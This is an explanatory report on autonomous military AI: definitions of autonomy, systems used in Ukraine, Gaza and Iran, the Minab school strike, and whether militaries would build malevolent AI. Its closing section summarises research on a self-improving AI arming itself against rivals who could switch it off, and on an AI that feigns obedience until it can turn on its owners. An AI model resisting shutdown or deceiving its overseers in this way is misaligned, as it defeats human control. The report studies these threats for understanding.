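# Hostile and autonomous military AI: whether armed forces would build it, why they adopt it quickly, and whether armed groups could obtain it

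## What do "hostile" and "autonomous" mean when said of military AI?

Military AI is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, plan operations, steer vehicles, propose targets and, in some weapons, attack those targets. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such weapons need not contain AI in the modern sense. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded them since the early 1980s.

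People disagree, with great confidence on both sides, about whether armed forces would build a hostile military AI, and much of the disagreement comes from the words they use. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out, partly over the use of Anthropic's model in "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz objected to that phrase, "because nobody knows what they mean", but not to the company's position.

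### One attack, step by step

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. Soldiers call the sequence of steps in such an attack a kill chain. Writers divide it in various ways, but five steps cover it: find, identify, decide, strike and assess.

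Sensors search an area for the tanks by detecting heat, shape, movement or radio emissions, and software can combine their data into one picture. A person may watch the video, or may only choose where the sensors point.

Software identifies a target by comparing sensor data with a "target profile", a stored description such as the outline of a military vehicle or the signal of a type of radar. An operator can check the match on a screen and reject it. If nobody checks, the weapon strikes whatever matches the profile. Neil Davison is an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, he asks how users can know, when they activate the weapon, that the shape that triggers the strike will be a military vehicle and not a civilian car.

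The decision to attack matters most legally, because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Software that ranks targets and recommends an order of attack, but leaves a human to approve or refuse, is a decision-support system. A human who must approve each attack is "in the loop". One who can watch and stop an attack is "on the loop", and one who can do neither is "out of the loop". Requiring human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias. Horowitz worries about this bias more than about runaway drone swarms, and most of all among senior leaders, who do not go through the training and procedures required of soldiers in the field.

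A pilot can steer each drone all the way to its target, or the drone can use terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch, often after jamming has cut the radio link. After the strike, an analyst can study the pictures to assess the result, or software can compare them with earlier ones and recommend a second attack. If that recommendation goes directly to the next drone, the sequence starts again without any human involvement.

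People can also shape an attack before it begins. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which lists limits on a weapon's parameters of use, such as the type of target, among the ways to keep control. The article's own, stricter position is that human input at earlier stages is no substitute for control during use. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether a well-chosen area, target type and time limit amount to human control, or whether a person must also watch the attack. People who think the limits are enough will accept weapons that others reject.

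### What the Pentagon means by "autonomous"

The most widely quoted definitions come from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". ("Engage" means attack.) The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a human can override but which will attack if the human does nothing.

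A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system itself may track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, time the shot and home in on the target. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank.

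The same drones, with the same hardware and software, can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on their orders. They are semi-autonomous if a commander selects a particular column of tanks for them to attack, but autonomous if the commander sends them to destroy any tank of that model in the valley. Just Security extends its example to a harder case, in which the drones arrive twenty minutes after the sighting and the formation has scattered to seek cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

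The distinction is even less clear in practice. Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can reportedly fly an entire mission autonomously, but the defence company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that users operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. For approval, the Department of Defense classifies weapons by the modes its planners intend, and it counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

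The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, but it does not ban any class of weapon. Its standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not use the phrase "human in the loop". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the standard's wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the whole directive.

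The idea of a human "in the loop" comes from outside the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, cites the separate American doctrine on targeting, which describes it as current practice, and a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That assurance describes how the department behaves, which officials can change without amending the directive. Horowitz argues, in the department's favour, that the duty to keep humans responsible for the use of force would survive the directive's repeal because it rests on the law of war and other Pentagon rules.

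Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The match is inexact. For example, a "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous because a pilot picked its target, even though the pilot can do nothing about it after launch.

### A rival definition, and the land mine

States have not agreed on a definition of "autonomous". The British Ministry of Defence has used the word only for systems that can choose a course of action without human oversight. France has at times set a stricter requirement, that a weapon be able to change its own rules of operation. A government with a definition this strict could buy weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous and still truthfully report that it has no autonomous weapons under its own definition.

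Negotiators have worked on the problem for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2026 their expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, including a working description close to the American one. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group left open whether the agreement would be binding. In November the treaty's review conference extended the talks by two years.

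The ICRC's definition sounds almost identical to the Pentagon's. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention. But the ICRC explains this differently. After a human activates the weapon, its sensors trigger the use of force when they detect something that matches a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. A weapon could meet this definition without containing a computer.

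The two definitions treat land mines differently. A soldier arms a mine and leaves, and weight on a pressure plate sets it off. The ICRC considers this an autonomous weapon, if an "unsophisticated" one, while the Pentagon lists mines among the things to which its directive does not apply. They differ because the two bodies have different jobs. The ICRC wants a category for every weapon triggered by its victim, because the effects of these weapons on civilians are the hardest to limit, and mines are its strongest evidence of this. The Pentagon wants to know which new programmes need extra scrutiny, and mines already have rules of their own.

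The ICRC excludes decision-support systems from its category of autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's definition covers weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the commanding software should itself count as an autonomous weapon, since programs that merge sensor feeds, assign targets and direct whole fleets of drones will soon select and attack targets without an operator. This change would bring many command programs under the Pentagon's directive, but the concern behind it is sound, because a rule that covers only the drone can miss the software that selects the targets.

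### Autonomy before machine learning

The Phalanx is a fast-firing gun on warships, the last defence against incoming missiles. According to Horowitz, when more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets and fires at them automatically. Supervisors can still cancel or suspend an attack. Navies have used such guns since the 1980s with little public alarm, because the guns sit on ships and shoot at objects that can't be confused with civilians.

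The Israeli Harpy, in service from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until its sensor detects a target. The Harpy searches for enemy radars, which it detects by their transmissions. According to Just Security, it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

A pilot who launches an ordinary radar-homing missile believes that an enemy radar stands at a certain place. Some distance out, the missile turns on its seeker, detects the radar and destroys it. The Harpy homes in much the same way, and nobody checks what stands next to the transmitter with either weapon. As Horowitz says of the missile, the radar might be on top of a school. Pentagon usage still classes the missile as semi-autonomous, because the pilot had a particular radar in mind, while the Harpy's crew may have had only an area and a type of signal. The missile's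 status under the ICRC's test is less certain. The test exempts weapons that merely lock on to a pre-defined target, but a seeker that turns on in flight and responds to any matching signal looks a lot like one that uses a target profile.

For these older weapons, engineers write rules in advance that specify which speeds, headings or radio signals count as a target, and other engineers can read and test each rule. Existing air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally use simple control software of this kind, according to a text on the website Derechos.

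In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing a rule. They collect thousands of images, label each by whether it shows, say, a Russian tank, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. In flight, the resulting image classifier labels each camera frame as "tank" or "no tank". Horowitz describes a loitering munition that checks frames this way until one matches, then attacks.

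Learned recognition makes it practical to use autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place. A missile heading for a ship or a transmitting radar has a signature simple enough to write down, but a person with a rifle does not, nor does a parked tank under a net, seen from an odd angle in bad light. The ICRC reports that militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians were absent or barriers kept them out. It also sees interest and investment moving towards a wider range of targets and settings.

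Nobody writes the rule that a trained classifier follows, so engineers cannot read it. They can measure how often the classifier errs on test images, but they often cannot explain why it gave a certain answer or predict its answer to a scene unlike any in the training data. Davison calls this "unpredictability by design". It does not come from randomness, since Horowitz describes the trained classifier as deterministic too, meaning that the same picture always yields the same answer. A model that keeps learning during use, however, changes after engineers have tested it. The ICRC wants a ban on weapons that learn their targets in this way.

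### Three senses of "hostile"

Because a machine has no enemies of its own, people who call military AI hostile mean either what its makers built it for or what it ends up doing, and these can differ. The three labels that follow were coined for this report and are not used by ministries or lawyers.

AI is *hostile on orders* when its makers built it to attack the enemies its commanders name, within set limits. A Phalanx that shoots down a missile is an example. The label doesn't imply good conduct, because orders can be criminal. When Schneider asked what good the rules were under a defence secretary who tells commanders to kill everybody on a boat, Horowitz replied that this would be a problem of whether the Pentagon follows the law, with or without AI.

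AI is *hostile without limits* when someone deliberately builds it to do harm indiscriminately or in a way nobody can call off. An example would be a swarm programmed to kill every person it detects in a city and to ignore any command to stop. A weapon doesn't qualify merely because it can't be recalled. Nobody can call back a radar-homing missile, but its fuel, its seeker and the pilot's choice of launch point limit what it can hit.

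AI is *hostile against orders* when it attacks people or systems that its operators did not want to attack. For example, a drone ordered to destroy tanks might attack a civilian bus because its classifier misidentifies the bus as a tank. The Department of Defense calls much of this "unintended engagement" and lists causes ranging from coding errors to jamming, decoys and enemy hacking. The department says it aims to reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels". It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach only by never firing. Any military that fields these weapons on such terms has therefore accepted some hostility against orders in advance.

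Whether militaries would build hostile AI depends on what "hostile" means. If it means AI that attacks on orders, they built it decades ago. If it means AI that attacks without limits, the answer depends on whether any government or commander would gain from a weapon that cannot be aimed or stopped, and the Phalanx is not evidence either way. If it means AI that attacks against orders, hardly anyone sets out to build it, so the useful question is how often it will happen by accident, which can be studied through test results and accident reports.

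People who mix the senses misunderstand each other. Horowitz argues that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, since an unreliable weapon endangers the soldiers who depend on it. This is a good reason to doubt that an army would want AI that is hostile against orders, but a weaker reason to expect that armies will avoid it. The ICRC replies that jamming, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make any autonomous system less reliable in war than in peacetime. Campaigners also mix the senses. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, one official speaks of "existential dangers" from autonomous weapons, which suggests AI that is hostile without limits. But the statement defines the weapons as those that select and engage targets by processing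 sensor data rather than on human input. Read literally, this definition includes the gun on the ship, and the campaigners propose to prohibit only some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

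## Which AI weapons and targeting systems are already in use?

Armed forces use AI in combat mainly to steer small attack drones through the last part of their flight and to help headquarters staff decide what to attack. The gravest accusations so far concern the headquarters software, although the drones look more like the weapons people worry about. Almost everything published about either use comes from manufacturers, armies or their critics, and outsiders can rarely inspect the software.

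### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter with an explosive and a camera. Its pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view and flies it into the target by radio. Jammers drown out the radio signal, so even a skilled pilot can lose the picture seconds before impact. Jamming works best at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the jammer that protects the target, and low enough for hills or buildings to block the signal.

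Terminal guidance takes over for those seconds. In its simplest form, the pilot finds a truck, puts a box round it on the screen and confirms. Software on the drone then searches each new camera frame for the patch that most resembles the boxed truck, and adjusts the motors to keep that patch in the centre until the drone hits it. The software tracks and steers without a radio link, but the pilot has already chosen which truck to attack, when, and with which drone, so the drone counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, like a fire-and-forget missile. If smoke hides the truck or a second one drives across the picture, the tracker may switch to something else, and a pilot who has lost the link can't stop the drone from hitting it.

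Horowitz described a more ambitious version to Schneider. Some Ukrainian drones may carry a library of targets they are allowed to hit, and can still attack if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Little changes if the library only helps the drone track the tank its pilot chose. But if the drone may search for any tank in the library after losing contact with its pilot, it becomes an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, though a video of the strike would look the same in both cases.

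The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from Kateryna Bondar, who wrote in a CSIS report of March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need six or seven drones for each hit without the software, and one or two with it. The estimate deserves some suspicion, because it does not come from a controlled trial, and the Ukrainian officials and developers who know these drones best also want foreign money to build more of them. The success rate will also be much higher if one counts only drones whose pilots had already locked on to a target, rather than all drones launched.

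Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, sounds less enthusiastic, although he sells semi-autonomous drones himself. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), he says that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He seems to be talking about software that has to find a target, while Bondar's estimate mostly concerns drones reaching a target that a pilot has already found, so the two figures don't really conflict. If both are roughly right, Ukrainian units have a practical reason, apart from any ethical ones, to leave finding targets to people.

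Terminal guidance was also rarer than the publicity suggested, at least until recently. Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German software company, announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, so even if all the kits arrived, they would have fitted fewer than one in a hundred, though other suppliers were selling kits too. Neither army publishes the share of its strikes that used terminal guidance, so any figure for late 2026 would be a guess. Adoption may have been slow partly because pilots can also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail kilometres of fibre-optic cable, although Horowitz points out that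 the cable can be cut.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency also listed foreign computer parts it had found inside. Those parts are good evidence that the drone could run such software, but much weaker evidence that a V2U has ever picked its own target in combat. The agency also had an interest in making the claim, because it wanted tighter sanctions on the parts.

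### Target recommendation in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledge using a decision-support system called the Gospel. It searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to the enemy, then recommends them to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass them on for attack. The system's appeal is its speed, since the Israeli air force had run out of targets in earlier wars in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and, with its AI-assisted system, had produced 100 in one day. Kochavi was boasting and may have exaggerated, and he didn't say how many of the 100 targets were valid.

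A second system, Lavender, lists people as possible targets. *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew sister site *Local Call* described it in April 2024 after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, engineers trained a model on data about known militants, and the model scored residents of Gaza by how closely they resembled those militants. Early in the war, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

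The same officers said that commanders routinely allowed between 5 and 20 civilian deaths for each suspected militant, and that aircraft often bombed these men at home with their families. The IDF denies this. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

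Both sides agree that the software existed and that a human approved each strike, but they disagree about how thorough that approval was. The officers spoke anonymously, but they were describing their own conduct and had little to gain by making it sound worse. The IDF could support its account by releasing approval records, but has not. Even if the officers are right about everything, the software explains only part of the harm. A more accurate Lavender would have listed fewer innocent men, but commanders would still have been prepared to kill the same number of neighbours along with each man on the list.

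The killing of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, involved the same division of labour between AI and people. Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer reported in April 2025 that Israeli officers used an AI tool to analyse phone calls, which helped them work out where he was. By their account, the location was about right, and people chose which weapons to use. The strikes killed Biari and more than 125 civilians.

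### Maven and the American strikes

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, grew out of that project and does much more than recognise objects. American forces used it in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, and on a far larger scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

Two weeks into the war on Iran, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained how Maven worked in a talk summarised in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven first combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. For a given target, it then identified the unit best placed to attack and drew up options for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions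 to use. Stanley was speaking at a Palantir conference, where failures were unlikely to get much attention, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a similar description in a less friendly setting. The article adds that Maven can suggest possible targets and help staff rank them, and that planners click and drag through work that used to take hours or days.

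The numbers are large but easy to misread. A Pentagon official's count of more than 100,000 Maven users includes everyone who opens the program for any purpose (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and the White House claimed over 13,000 in the first 38 days, but these figures count everything attacked. *The Washington Post*, as relayed by Military Times, credited Maven with hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. That doesn't mean the software discovered hundreds of targets, since many were fixed sites that analysts had listed years earlier.

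Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. According to Military Times, it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources mention only scanning and summarising documents. The differences matter because a ranking affects what gets bombed first, and an officer who signs a machine-written legal justification may have done less legal thinking than the signature implies. Even a summary can leave out information that would have led officers to spare a building.

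The Pentagon will keep using AI for this work after it stops using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was rushing to replace Anthropic's models in its classified work. AFP had already reported in June that xAI's Grok was in use within Maven during the Iran strikes.

Maven correctly identifies roughly 60% of objects, according to Military Times, which cites Pentagon data. Bloomberg reported the same figure in early 2024, along with 84% for human analysts, so the 60% figure may well be out of date. It also covers only recognising objects in images, which is a small part of what Maven now does.

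In the spring of 2026, according to CNN, an American special operations intelligence report written partly with AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Somebody checked further and found the mistake in time, unlike at Minab, but aircraft had already taken off for an operation to intercept the ship.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Early Iranian reports put the death toll at 168, a figure many later articles repeat.

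Much of what went wrong did not involve AI. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures show that by 2016 a wall separated the school from the rest of the compound. The school had its own entrances, a playground and a website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, says that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

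The Pentagon has investigated the school strike in Iran but has not published its findings. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported in July that investigators had given their findings in April to Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources saying that officials meant to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Everything known about its contents therefore comes from people who spoke without permission, and their accounts changed over the year.

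In March, Albergotti's sources blamed humans. Analysts had probably put the compound on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades, and reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt it. The reviewers could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. If the sources are right, AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti also says that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong", a strong conclusion to draw from anonymous sources less than three weeks after the attack.

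By September the software had become harder to defend. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's report that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also had little time, because the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening attack, and too few people, because it had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

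Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may accurately describe its contract. But after the attack, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that officers had been relying on a check that the earlier version either lacked or did poorly.

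Three CNN sources complicate this account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they say that staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. If officers saw a warning and overrode it, they can hardly blame the software for failing to warn them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and the target later appeared in another without them. The full report would presumably clarify whether this happened.

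Officials familiar with the inquiry say that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Nobody has yet established that AI chose the school, that it misread a picture of the school, or that Claude was involved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the stronger claim that Maven recommended the site as a target, but this is a second-hand report in a minor outlet and needs confirmation. Even if the claim is true, Maven may only have passed on an entry that humans had put in the database. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that humans kept the final decision on what to attack. Members of Congress asked in March whether a human had verified this target and have received no public answer.

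According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that American forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission found that they had failed to verify this intelligence adequately and had attacked despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. It found reasonable grounds to call this a war crime. The intelligence about a commander is hard to reconcile with the account of a forgotten entry on an old list, and the leaks have not explained it. The mission's legal reasoning would hold whatever Maven displayed, because the people who attack a target have a duty to verify it.

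### The Libyan drone

The Minab strike may have involved a great deal of AI, but the missile flew to coordinates it was given. The most frequently cited case of a machine finding and attacking people by itself is much older, and the evidence for it consists of a few sentences.

In 2020, forces of Libya's government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Within weeks, news outlets reported that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

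The panel did not quite say that a Kargu had attacked without an operator. It joined ordinary remotely operated drones and autonomous weapons with "or" in one sentence, and didn't say which of them hit what. It named no date, place or victim for an attack by a Kargu without an operator. The sentence about the data connection describes what the weapon could do, and a drone with terminal guidance can also finish an attack without a connection after its operator has picked the target. The panel was there to investigate breaches of the embargo, and its photographs of Kargu wreckage prove that somebody had brought the weapon to Libya in breach of it, but they don't show which mode the drone was in.

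The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu, said later in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but the company had earlier advertised the drone's autonomous abilities to customers. A Kargu may have attacked people autonomously in Libya, but proving it would require the drone's logs or a credible account from the people who launched it.

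### How much of this is autonomous?

Few of the systems in use are autonomous in the strict sense, because a person still chooses or approves the target. The Gospel, Lavender and Maven recommend targets and people approve them, even if quickly. A Tomahawk flies to a location that someone selected, and a Ukrainian drone follows a truck that its pilot has marked. Large language models are even further from controlling weapons. Horowitz points out that an autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in the cloud cannot control one.

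The clearest wartime examples are still the defensive weapons that navies have had for decades. In January 2024, the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship. Loitering munitions are harder to classify. Azerbaijan used the Israeli Harop, a successor to the Harpy, against Armenian forces in 2020. The Harop can home in on a radar by itself, but an operator can also watch through its camera and choose the target. Azerbaijan's videos of the explosions don't show whether the operator or the weapon chose the target.

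The drones in Ukraine raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Some may already search for their own targets after losing contact with their operators. These are probably a small share of the total, because few drones had even simple terminal guidance in 2024 and the software copes badly with camouflage. But a manufacturer could change the software of a drone that follows a chosen truck so that it looks for trucks itself, and the drone would look the same. Anyone counting autonomous weapons from wreckage and video will therefore miss when they become common, unless an army using them discloses it.

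## Would a military deliberately build an AI meant to do harm?

Armed forces already build machines that attack on orders, such as the Phalanx and the Harpy, and are widely expected to buy more. People disagree about whether a military would build AI that is hostile without limits.

Such an AI might harm people indiscriminately, be impossible to recall, or both, and governments have accepted indiscriminate harm before. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He said that Soviet planners had calculated that the United States would find the loss of 40–45% of its economy unacceptable, and that American planners used a figure of 30–40% for the Soviet economy. Destruction on that scale would kill a large part of a country's population. Generals who plan for it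 will not refuse an AI weapon merely because it would kill civilians. They might refuse it because they could lose control of it, so whether they would build it depends mostly on how much control matters to them.

### The case that they would

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that the deliberate design of dangerous AI is the most important problem in AI safety. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways AI can become dangerous by whether the danger arises before or after a system's release, and by its cause: someone's purpose, a mistake, the environment (such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory), or changes the system makes to itself. Deliberate design is the first category, covering dangers created on purpose before release.

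Yampolskiy gives two reasons to worry about AI designed to do harm. First, if its makers build in the danger on purpose, sceptics can't give their common reply that the danger may never appear in a finished system. Second, a malicious designer can combine every other kind of fault in one system, making it at least as dangerous as any accident could. Yampolskiy writes that militaries fund most AI researchers, and that the main purposefully dangerous machines are therefore robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons. Humans still approved lethal attacks when he wrote, but he considered this a logistical limitation that a military could drop at any time.

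Yampolskiy's claim about funding came without a source and has not held up well. Turchin and Denkenberger share many of his fears, but their 2018 paper, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, described the main AI race as one between companies and universities. His remark about the human operator has held up better, since Ukraine's guided drones may need only new software to operate without one. The argument about combining faults shows how bad a malicious AI could be, but it gives no reason to think that anyone would order one.

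Yampolskiy's argument goes wrong when it moves from robot soldiers and drones, which he calls purposefully dangerous, to AI "made malevolent on purpose". A robot soldier is dangerous to the people its commanders want to kill, but whether that makes it malevolent depends on who is judging. Yampolskiy himself points out that people in the West might call an AI malevolent if the Islamic State had built it, to specification, to enforce religious law, and that the Islamic State might say the same of an AI built to enforce liberal democracy. If "malevolent" means only "built to hurt somebody", the claim is true but trivial, because every army already owns such machines. If it means "built to hurt everybody", robot soldiers are no evidence for it. Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher John Searle, who finds it easy to imagine robots programmed to kill every human they recognise, but that doesn't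 show that any military would want them.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because a machine that can find, outwit and kill enemy soldiers needs little more than a new list of targets to do the same to anyone else. A military that builds AI to attack on orders has therefore done most of the development work for a hacker, a mutinous officer or a later government that wants fewer limits. Yampolskiy covers this danger under purposeful harm after release, where he mentions hackers who take over a military robot.

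In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might build a malevolent AI, starting with militaries, which they say would do it to achieve dominance. But to achieve dominance, a military needs something left to dominate and a force that still takes orders. Only the doomsday cults and a few disturbed individuals on the list have an obvious motive for unlimited harm. Pistono and Yampolskiy think that wanting to subjugate a particular group is enough to make such an AI attractive. That is plausible, and a government could do terrible things by using tireless machines to crush its own citizens, but it would still want the machines to obey.

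The paper is more persuasive about the two conditions that Pistono and Yampolskiy say would make such a project possible, which are secret code and no review by outside experts. Defence programmes often meet both conditions, and officials can refuse questions in the name of national security. Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do* ended on the thought that a malicious AI could do nothing worse to humanity than humans have already done or threatened to do. This is roughly true of the outcomes, but people who set out to commit atrocities have always needed many helpers, some of whom have refused. An AI that replaced the helpers would remove that obstacle.

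### An AI that arms itself

Turchin and Denkenberger think that a military AI could arise even if nobody asks for a malicious AI. They consider an AI that repeatedly improves its own design until it far exceeds human ability. If its goals cover the whole planet or have no end date, governments, companies and other AIs will sometimes stand in its way, and some of them could switch it off. The AI therefore has a reason to acquire the means to defeat them, whatever its ultimate goal. Turchin and Denkenberger say this applies even to an AI with kind aims, because it could not protect people from a rival AI unless it could beat that rival.

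The argument depends heavily on how many rivals there are and how quickly the first AI pulls ahead. If 1,000 teams succeeded at random times over one year, the average gap between them would be just under nine hours (8,760 hours divided by 1,000). Turchin and Denkenberger give about eight. Their second paper, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, assumes about 100 teams spread over two years, which makes the gap about seven days. If the first AI needed months to outgrow everyone else, rivals would appear in the meantime and the AIs might arm against each other, but if it needed only hours, it could win with little fighting. Both numbers of teams are guesses, and the calculation treats the teams as independent, although they copy one another and a few have far more computing power than the rest.

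An AI that rebels early has to escape its owners while it is still improving itself. One that cooperates avoids this, and its owners can help if it crashes. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that cooperative projects would advance faster, and that the owners most interested in using an AI to dominate the outside world would probably be military. But the second paper adds that the AI could cooperate until very late and then turn on its owners once it no longer needed them. Commanders who had insisted on an obedient weapon would not be protected in that case, because the AI would have passed every test of obedience.

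Pistono and Yampolskiy expect a malevolent AI to avoid armed force, because armies are conspicuous and their movements give humans time to respond. They think it would work through companies, lobbying and suspicion between governments. Turchin and Denkenberger disagree, partly because they define "military" more broadly, as any instrument that can kill an opponent or change his will without negotiation, including propaganda and hacking. But they also expect an AI that is short of time to choose simple and brutal methods, because subtler ones take longer to plan.

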